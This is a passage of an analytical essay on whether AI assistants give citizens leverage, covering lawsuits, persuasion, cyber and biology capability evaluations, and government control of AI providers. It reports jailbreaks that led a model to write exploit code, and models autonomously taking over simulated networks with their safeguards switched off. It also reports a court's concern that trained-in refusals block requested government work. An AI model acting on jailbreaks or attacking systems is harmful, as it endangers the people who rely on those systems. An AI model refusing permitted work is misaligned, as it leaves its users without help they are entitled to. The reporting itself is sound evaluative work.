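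Part of the explanation may be that people in a firm learn together what a lone owner has to work out by herself. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces productivity gains from AI to organisation capital, the lasting knowledge a firm builds up about how to do its own work. An employee who leaves to start a business can take her AI subscription with her, but much of that knowledge is useful only inside the firm she left.

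## Turning AI assistance into legal claims, votes and organised groups

A citizen who can't outspend a landlord or a ministry may still win a court ruling against them, persuade voters to replace the people in charge, or join others in refusing to cooperate. These efforts take a lot of writing and planning, which AI assistants do cheaply and often well. They also depend on other people, such as a judge, voters, or a neighbour who has promised to join a rent strike.

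### Lawsuits without lawyers

For about twenty years, roughly 11 per cent of civil cases in American federal courts, excluding prisoners' petitions, involved someone without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share rose to 14.5 per cent in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8 per cent in 2025. They counted 41,490 such cases in 2025, up from an average of 23,210 a year between 2005 and 2022. Almost all the growth came from people bringing cases. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer became slightly rarer, so the increase has not reached people being sued, as Laura Mack was.

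Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model the choice behind these numbers. A person with a claim worth v can hire a lawyer for a fee p, represent herself or drop the matter. She wins with probability L if she has a lawyer and with a lower probability S if she does not. Drafting her own papers costs her d in time and effort, and AI cuts that cost by a fraction a. She represents herself when

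(1 − a)d / S ≤ v ≤ (p − (1 − a)d) / (L − S).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins half the time, while people on their own win a tenth of the time and put $800 worth of effort into drafting. Without AI, people represent themselves if their claims are worth between $8,000 and $10,500. If AI cuts that effort by three quarters, the range widens to between $2,000 and $12,000. People with small claims now sue instead of giving up, and a few with larger claims do without a lawyer they would have hired. The chance of winning alone is still one in ten, so filings can grow quickly while most of the people filing lose.

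Court records show a similar pattern. Shah and Levy examined cases that involved someone without a lawyer and ended within six months. Judges dismissed about 60 per cent of them before AI tools spread and 63 per cent afterwards, and clear wins for the people without lawyers stayed below 1 per cent. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 per cent of cases, but their number more than doubled, from roughly 390 to over 900 a quarter. The figures do not include what anyone received, but if a typical settlement is worth having, several hundred more people now benefit each quarter.

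AI can make a complaint look better without making it more likely to succeed. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs for three features of AI-written prose, such as unusually even sentence lengths. Among recent complaints not written on a court form, those with high scores cited more law (6.0 citations per thousand words, against 4.4 for the rest), but judges dismissed them more often (61.1 per cent, against 53.6 per cent). This does not prove that AI harmed anyone's case. Many plaintiffs with high-scoring complaints may have had weak claims that they would never have filed without AI, and some low-scoring complaints probably had help from AI too.

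To win a lawsuit, a plaintiff has to file a complaint and then spend months answering motions, collecting evidence and meeting deadlines. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 test in which the best AI model fully completed only about a quarter of the long legal tasks. Better models may therefore raise win rates, which drafting help alone has not done.

The people using AI to sue are not especially poor, either. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who got a fee waiver, which is for people who can't afford to file, fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent. But AI seems to have brought in newcomers more than it has helped habitual litigants, since 79 per cent of the high-scoring complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70 per cent of the others.

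Researchers disagree about how much of the increase AI caused. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* blames growing household debt and the government's retreat in 2025 from civil rights and consumer cases, which left people to sue for themselves. That retreat cannot explain the first jump, because the 2024 fiscal year ended before the change of government. Debt is harder to rule out. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts and found that self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases. Prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots, but they are also less likely to fall behind on a car loan. (All three researchers work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI.)

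The text of the complaints is more direct evidence. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 federal complaints through an AI detector, which flagged one of the 800 filed between 2019 and 2022 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. Such detectors make mistakes, particularly with text that people have edited, as Georgetown Law notes, but this one flagged so few of the earlier complaints that the later rise is hard to dismiss as error. AI is probably an important cause of the surge, though its exact share is unknown.

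State courts matter more to most people because they hear over 90 per cent of American civil cases. More than a third of the civil suits filed in 2026 in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties show signs of AI use, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). That figure excludes debt collection, where a few companies file most of the cases and often win because the debtor never responds. Georgetown Law cites evidence that these companies also use AI, which can help a collector sue thousands of people as well as help a tenant bring a single case.

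An assistant can also help with an insurance appeal, a benefit claim or a request for public records, by making it easier to ask for something the law entitles a person to. But drafting is only part of the difficulty. A plaintiff in a Social Security case in federal court has to find a legal error in the agency's decision, and Cohen-Sasson found that the share of these plaintiffs who had no lawyer fell by 2.3 percentage points after AI tools spread. Appeals inside an agency, where the rules are looser, may follow a different pattern.

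### The cost of answering

A lawsuit can give a citizen leverage before it is decided, because the other side has to pay someone to answer it. Futurism's *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"* reports that large numbers of AI-written motions have pushed some clients' legal bills from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands. A company facing such a bill might settle even a weak case. But judges often order the person who filed the motions to pay those costs, and a tenant, unlike a company, could not afford them.

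Courts also have more work. By the spring of 2025, cases involving people without lawyers were generating 158 per cent more docket entries per court in their first six months than before AI. Each entry is a motion, response, order or hearing that takes up the court's time. Shah and Levy compare the courts with *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine that closed to submissions in 2023 when AI-written stories swamped its editors. Federal courts cannot close to new cases, and much of a cheap complaint's value comes from the court's duty to respond to it.

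Judges can still penalise people for bad filings. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes fines and even orders to shred filings. Invented citations give judges a good reason to be strict. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, reports that mortgage companies' lawyers complain of such citations in suits that borrowers file themselves. But lawyers also submit briefs with fabricated citations. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports at least 1,000 such incidents.

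### Persuasion and the price of an audience

In politics, a citizen usually has to persuade many people who have no duty to respond. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can help. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, each person rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

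Most of the human groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The table gives the average shift in agreement compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
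| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | Eight more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to supply information | About 13 |

AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI replied almost at once with an average of 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached humans. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true, and people mostly could not spot the false ones.

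In the last experiment, professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and Claude raised it by 21p. This matters because changing people's opinions often doesn't change what they do. But the donors were giving away a bonus they had just received, and four and a half months later neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. The shifts in political opinion also faded, and the shift produced by AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

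A tenants' group could never have hired a team of champion debaters, but it can now use AI that is more persuasive at little cost. It still lacks an audience. People in the experiments earned about £12 an hour, so 14 minutes of each person's time cost about £2.80. At that rate, a campaign would have to spend about £280,000 to talk to 100,000 voters, before paying for the AI. It might need to reach them again shortly before the election, because the effect fades. Well-funded campaigns can afford this, and the money to reach people matters more when persuasion itself is cheap.

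A union or a church can also reach people without spending much money, because it already has members who will read its messages. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their results come from conversations between strangers, and a long-time neighbour may persuade people whom no chatbot could. A group with many members and little money could therefore gain a lot from AI, perhaps by using it to help members prepare for their own conversations. Companies that run the models have a different advantage, because they can decide which positions their systems will argue for.

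### Coordinating is cheaper, but joining is still risky

Members of some groups can act together without meeting or trusting one another. People without lawyers used to file about 45 cases a year in Vermont's federal district court. In the 2024 fiscal year they filed more than 1,100, and almost all of the growth came from immigrants asking the court to make the immigration agency decide their long-delayed applications. According to The Decoder, online guides recommended having Microsoft Copilot, a free AI assistant, draft the petition, paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it, and filing in Vermont because the court had a reputation for speed.

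This way of organising worked because each applicant could benefit from her own petition even if nobody else filed one. The applicants needed only good instructions, the filing fee and a court with the authority to make the agency act. A successful petition made the agency decide an application, but the agency could still refuse it.

A protest or a rent strike is harder, because each person depends on the others. Kenya's protests against the 2024 Finance Bill, which would have raised taxes, are an early case involving generative AI. Opponents of the bill built chatbots to explain it. President William Ruto abandoned the bill after crowds entered parliament and police shot protesters. The chatbots made the bill easier to understand and explain to others, but the people who went to parliament still had to face the police, and their willingness to do so put far more pressure on the president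 than explaining the bill could have.

An assistant can make coordination easier by finding volunteers, translating leaflets and drawing up a rota. It cannot replace a striker's lost wages or serve her jail sentence, and a record of her conversations with it may become evidence against her. It can reduce the danger only indirectly, by helping more people to join at once. Suppose a landlord can evict at most 20 tenants a month. If 50 tenants withhold their rent, each faces a 40 per cent chance of eviction in the first month. If 1,000 do, the chance is 2 per cent. Each tenant is safer when more take part, but the first 50 have to act before they know whether the others will join as promised.

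AI could make such promises harder to believe. When it took an hour to write to a politician, a thousand letters were good evidence that a thousand people cared. If an assistant can write each letter in seconds, or invent the people who sign them, the letters are much weaker evidence. The same is true of online pledges to strike. Organisers may therefore have to rely more on signs of support that AI cannot easily fake, such as a full meeting hall or money paid into a strike fund.

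### A thousand complaints to one agency

A hypothetical case shows the limits of both legal claims and organising. A large landlord has left 1,000 flats without proper heating. In the same week, every tenant uses an AI assistant to write a complaint to the city's housing agency, with photographs, dates and the relevant rule. The agency can investigate 50 complaints a month.

If the tribunal does nothing unusual, the last tenant waits 20 months. The effect of this delay depends on what the law requires in the meantime. English tenants who challenge a rent rise save money when the tribunal is slow, but tenants without heating stay cold while the landlord saves money on repairs.

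The agency might introduce a $50 fee. If that deterred 700 people, the agency could clear the remaining 300 complaints in six months, but the tenants who dropped out would mostly be those with the least money, not those with the weakest cases. If the tenants organised and the rules allowed a joint complaint, the fee would come to five cents each, and an assistant could combine a thousand sets of photographs into one file.

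The agency could also use AI to screen the complaints. Some Californian judges are already testing an AI clerk, and the judges who lead Los Angeles's criminal courts have suggested that it could eventually help with prisoners' claims of racial bias, according to Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). In the housing case, software might reject hundreds of similarly worded complaints as spam, or it might find that 800 of them concern the same six boilers, which one inspector could visit in a week. How the agency used the software would depend largely on whether anyone could punish it for ignoring tenants, such as a judge who hears appeals or a mayor who wants their votes.

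If the agency orders repairs for the tenants and the landlord ignores the order, someone has to fine him, seize his rents or send in a contractor at his expense. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) gives the example of a homeowner who paid $25,000 for bathroom work that a contractor never did. A chatbot wrote her a decent petition to sue him. If she won and he refused to pay, she would need officials with the power to take the money from his bank account.

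An AI assistant adds most to a citizen's leverage where courts or voters can already make powerful people act, but ordinary people seldom use that power because it takes too much time or skill. David's rent appeal in London met those conditions, but Gota Chanturia's protest fines in Georgia did not, because the courts confirmed them.

This counts against the diffusion claim, because assistants seem to help least in the countries where people most need protection from their government. They could still help earlier, while a government is trying to weaken courts that still work, because more people could challenge it and would have a reason to defend the courts. But the government and its legislature also set the number of judges and the fees for filing a claim. A government that wanted to keep its critics out of court could raise the fees and justify the increase by citing a real surge in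 AI-written complaints.

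## Cyber and weapons knowledge: where thinking does produce force

Cyber and weapons knowledge are the strongest counterexamples to the premise that help with thinking gives people little force, money or control over infrastructure. A citizen who uses an AI assistant to earn money or win a court case still needs a customer or a judge to act, but breaking into a computer network may require nobody else. The work consists of reading, guessing, writing code and trying again, and an intruder who succeeds can shut down a payment system or a power plant. Weapons knowledge is the weaker of the two examples because someone who learns how to make a weapon still has to make it, though the knowledge can make that easier.

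### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

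A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower is closer to an attack on infrastructure because it focuses on the kind of computers that run industrial equipment. But both networks were easy targets, because nobody was defending them, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and the models started with network access.

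AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no planted way to break in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which many households could afford.

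These results don't show that anyone with $168 can break into a well-run company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A real attacker also has to avoid being noticed. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 52 per cent against 51. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

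AISI, however, regards its results as a minimum, because a bigger budget or a human partner could improve them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks on their own. The premise therefore looks wrong for at least one kind of force, if the target is poorly defended and the attacker can get an unrestricted model.

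Attackers already use AI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The Cyber Security Centre received more reports of such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The Centre also expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure over the next two years. But the likely attackers, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, are Russia, China and other hostile states, which already have plenty of force.

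Such attacks are also a poor way for citizens to put pressure on their own government. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a hack disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. The department pays pensions and benefits, so the failure mostly affects people who depend on them. Tenants who shut down a housing agency's computers would delay the handling of their own complaints. An attacker can use a security flaw only until the owner repairs it, whereas workers can strike again next year. Sabotage would also drive away the cautious, respectable supporters who, in Chenoweth's account, help unarmed movements win.

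### A trial with beginners in a biology laboratory

AI helps less when the work takes physical skill and equipment as well as thought. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it could help beginners do laboratory work that could be put to harmful use. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, were offered up to 39 four-hour sessions to work without guidance on tasks that modelled the production of a virus. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety filters. The other half had only the internet.

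The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

However, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before they stopped. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI could have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them.

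Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach manual skills better than text. The work was also easier in the trial than it would be elsewhere, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials.

The trial supports the premise that knowledge produces little force, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025. It is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that newer models could do. It also did not test whether AI helps trained biologists.

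### Who gets the strongest models

Developers have responded to these risks with tiered access. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview only to critical industry partners, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*. It also started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. In June, Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, to approved organisations and Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, to the public.

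OpenAI has drawn a similar line. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to open the model's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that its safety checks would sometimes block legitimate work too.

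A newer model can be less useful to the public for this kind of work. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying users with tighter limits on cybersecurity help. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the company acknowledges that the model helps less than GPT-6 Astra did with cybersecurity tasks that OpenAI's rules allow. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* reports that the company has also made a separate model for authorised research into security flaws.

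Approved organisations tend to be large. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* lists 16 participants in an earlier OpenAI programme, all of them financial, technology or security companies, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, BlackRock and Nvidia. Admitting them makes sense, because millions of people suffer if a large bank's systems fail, and its customers benefit when it repairs them. But a tenants' union or an opposition newspaper may also have powerful enemies, and would find it harder to show that it can use such a model safely.

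Suppose a demonstrator in Tbilisi asked her AI assistant to disable the cameras around parliament. A model that could do this could also disable the cameras at a bank or the monitors in a hospital, and its provider could not tell from her request whether she was a protester or a thief. The provider therefore has good reason to refuse such requests from everyone, but the interior ministry doesn't need the model's help because it already runs the cameras.

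The same abilities that could make civilian AI a counterweight to armed force also make it dangerous to distribute. A company that takes misuse seriously will keep those abilities from the public, so only states and large firms will have them. This is a serious problem for the diffusion claim, because its supporters cannot assume that everyone will get the strongest abilities.

The conflict affects only some of what an assistant does. Citizens can still use one to read a ministry's accounts, draft an appeal or plan a strike without it being able to attack computers. The restrictions matter most in a future where automation has removed the leverage citizens get from their work and from soldiers' reluctance to fire. Citizens might then want AI to provide force of their own, which is the help a responsible provider would be least willing to give.

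### Arguments for restricting and for spreading

Some people accept concentrated power for the sake of safety. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum essay by a contributor named Felix, assumes that advanced AI will make some extremely destructive weapons cheap and that no defence will work against all of them. Threats of retaliation may restrain a few governments, but they become less reliable as more people get the weapons. Felix concludes that a central authority, stronger than everyone else, would have to prevent the weapons from spreading. The public could still use AI for medicine and other purposes once that authority had restricted AI's dangerous abilities.

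The spread of such weapons matters because many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose nine governments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of using one in a given year. The chance that at least one would do so would be about 0.9 per cent. If a million people had the weapon and each was a thousand times less likely to use it, the chance would be about 63 per cent. This assumes that they decide independently, but one person could attack however peaceful the other 999,999 were.

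Felix is less persuasive about what would happen to everyone else. Felix argues that AI could make a good life so cheap to provide that everyone could have one if the few people in charge were even a little altruistic. A commenter replies that people also enjoy having power over others, often more than they enjoy helping them. The commenter argues that ordinary people became politically important when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and that they must remain a threat to avoid subjection. The commenter therefore welcomes cheap offensive weapons. Felix uses North Korea's nuclear weapons to show that a weaker party can deter a stronger one, and the commenter answers that North Korea's citizens have nothing similar to deter their own government.

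The commenter's worry about rulers fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which elites share power because they fear revolution. But a revolution needs many people to act together, which gives some protection against any one person's aims. A weapon that one person can use lacks that protection, because it would give the same power to someone who wanted fair elections and someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible.

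Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to spread the means of defence instead. Since 2023 he has argued for what he calls d/acc, short for defensive or decentralised acceleration. He thinks some technologies make attack easier and others make defence easier, and that people are freer where defence is easy because they don't have to submit to a powerful protector. He therefore wants faster progress on defences such as vaccines, clean indoor air, encryption and secure software, without a central authority controlling them.

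Felix considers Buterin's approach unworkable against the worst weapons, because defenders have to prepare for every kind of attack, while an attacker can look for whatever they have neglected or start two pandemics at once. But Felix accepts that cryptography favours defenders. The approach therefore seems strongest in computing and weakest against a weapon that only has to succeed once. It could still reduce the number of abilities that need restricting.

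Others argue that in computer security, defenders gain the most from wide access to AI. The owner of a system can test it openly and as often as they like, and a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. During OpenAI's tests, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, which the company was reporting to its maintainers. If thousands of volunteers could use equally capable models, they would presumably find more flaws, including some in programs that no large firm cares about.

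This depends on people installing fixes before attackers use the flaws. The Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to do so within hours, not days. A charity with one part-time technician will struggle with that, whatever AI it has. It may also get the most capable AI later than others do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the months before downloadable models gain abilities similar to those of the strongest closed models as time for defenders to prepare, but only defenders with access to those closed models can make full use of it.

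### Protection and leverage

Better defences could help protect citizens from governments as well as criminals. When Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the model found a flaw in a popular mobile operating system that could let a malicious app read private data without permission. A government could exploit a flaw like that to read an organiser's messages, so fixing it would protect the organiser too.

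Whether this gives her any leverage depends on what else she has. In the invented example of a general strike, the ruler could use AI to find the organisers, which would cancel the benefit of the strikers' AI assistants. Secure phones that kept the organisers hidden would preserve that benefit, so he would still concede if people produced nine tenths of output. If they produced only a fifth, he would refuse even if he couldn't find any of the organisers. Protection can therefore preserve the leverage citizens get from their work, but it can't replace that work.

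A secure phone also does little good if agents can force its owner to unlock it, as they forced the Nakhii sisters in Iran to give up their passwords. Governments can use the same defensive tools to secure their camera networks and, eventually, their robots. Wide access to these tools could therefore make both citizens and the state safer from hacking, and remove whatever chance citizens had of hacking the state. But the state would still have its police, and it could still order a bank to freeze someone's account.

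## What governments can do through the companies that run the assistants

A government that wants to freeze a protester's money can write to her bank. It can act against her AI assistant in a similar way, because most assistants run on a provider's computers, and the provider has offices and staff that the law can reach. The last premise of the resource objection is that governments and large companies control the systems that citizens' assistants run on. A government might use that control to make a provider withdraw a model, to set the terms on which the government itself buys one, to obtain what users have typed, or to change what an assistant will say.

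### Withdrawing a model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards (Kahn, 2026). Export controls restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, but US law can also treat giving it to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The order therefore covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

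CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic cut off every user because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Americans therefore lost access along with foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to tell the two groups apart. Nationality checks would let Americans keep their access during another such order, but providers would then hold proof of their users' identities, which investigators could demand.

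The government cited national security. It feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models (get round their safeguards), according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The fear came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, because every provider's safeguards have similar gaps. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5,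 could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law setting out a fair and transparent process for doing so.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, which it badly wanted to make available again. The government also had a reason to act before it was certain, because nobody can take back information a model has already given an attacker. But if much weaker models could do the same work, as Anthropic found, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little. Anthropic also says its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, and that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed.

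The government first relented for large organisations. On 26 June it approved the return of Mythos 5, the less restricted model, to a group that Bove puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got the safer model, Fable 5, back the next day. This was five days after the organisations' approval and nineteen days after the public had lost access.

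In return, Anthropic promised to give government evaluators early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. In its letter, Commerce cited the company's commitments as its basis for lifting the controls, and reserved the right to bring back licensing if Anthropic broke them or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

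Early access makes sense as a safety measure because evaluators can find dangerous flaws before criminals do. It also means parts of the government will see the strongest models before citizens can use them, which supports the claim that those who control force get equal or better AI.

The suspension affected users much less than a complete shutdown would have, because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available. A tenant who had been using Fable 5 to draft an appeal could have finished it with Claude Opus 4.8, and would probably have noticed little difference. An order covering every capable model would have caused her more trouble, because the suspension lasted nineteen days, which is longer than many legal deadlines.

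A government may be able to restrict a model by asking the company, without issuing an order. Politico, cited by Bove, reported that the administration had asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 from the market voluntarily. DW reported that the United States also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A company can refuse such a request, but if it agrees, its users have no order to challenge in court.

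People outside the United States are more exposed, since export controls are aimed at them. A demonstrator in Tbilisi could lose an American assistant because of a decision in Washington unrelated to Georgia. Georgia's government could block the service at home, but it has no comparable authority over a company in San Francisco and could not easily make the provider work for it. A foreign provider can therefore be safer than a domestic one for someone who mainly fears her own government.

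### Setting the terms of sale

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what the government could do with an assistant it had bought. Since March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used a special version of Claude under a policy that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn it told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

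Lethal autonomous warfare and AI surveillance are both forms of automated enforcement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, requiring surveillance to be "lawful" is a weak limit, because it permits any kind that legislators have not yet forbidden.

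Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the government. Or he might compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case, found these threats hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

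Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even non-military business. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

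| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Designation | Unlawful | Upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and had punished the company without giving it a chance to respond. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which it wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. The government had also abandoned its main argument, that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation, because the company has no access to the model once the military has installed it.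 The day after the government designated Anthropic a risk, an official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court took the danger more seriously. Its majority pointed out that restrictions trained into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

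Much of the legal disagreement was about the word "manipulate". The Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, and that the company's motives don't matter, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Section 3252, the law in the California case, requires an adversary, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic was not one. Both rulings can therefore be right about the statutes, but they reach opposite conclusions about why the government acted.

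Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in her D.C. Circuit dissent that Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She said contractors would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. If a safety limit can get a company labelled a security risk, companies that hope to sell to the military have a reason to leave such limits out. This could affect civilians too, because some companies may use the same model for everyone.

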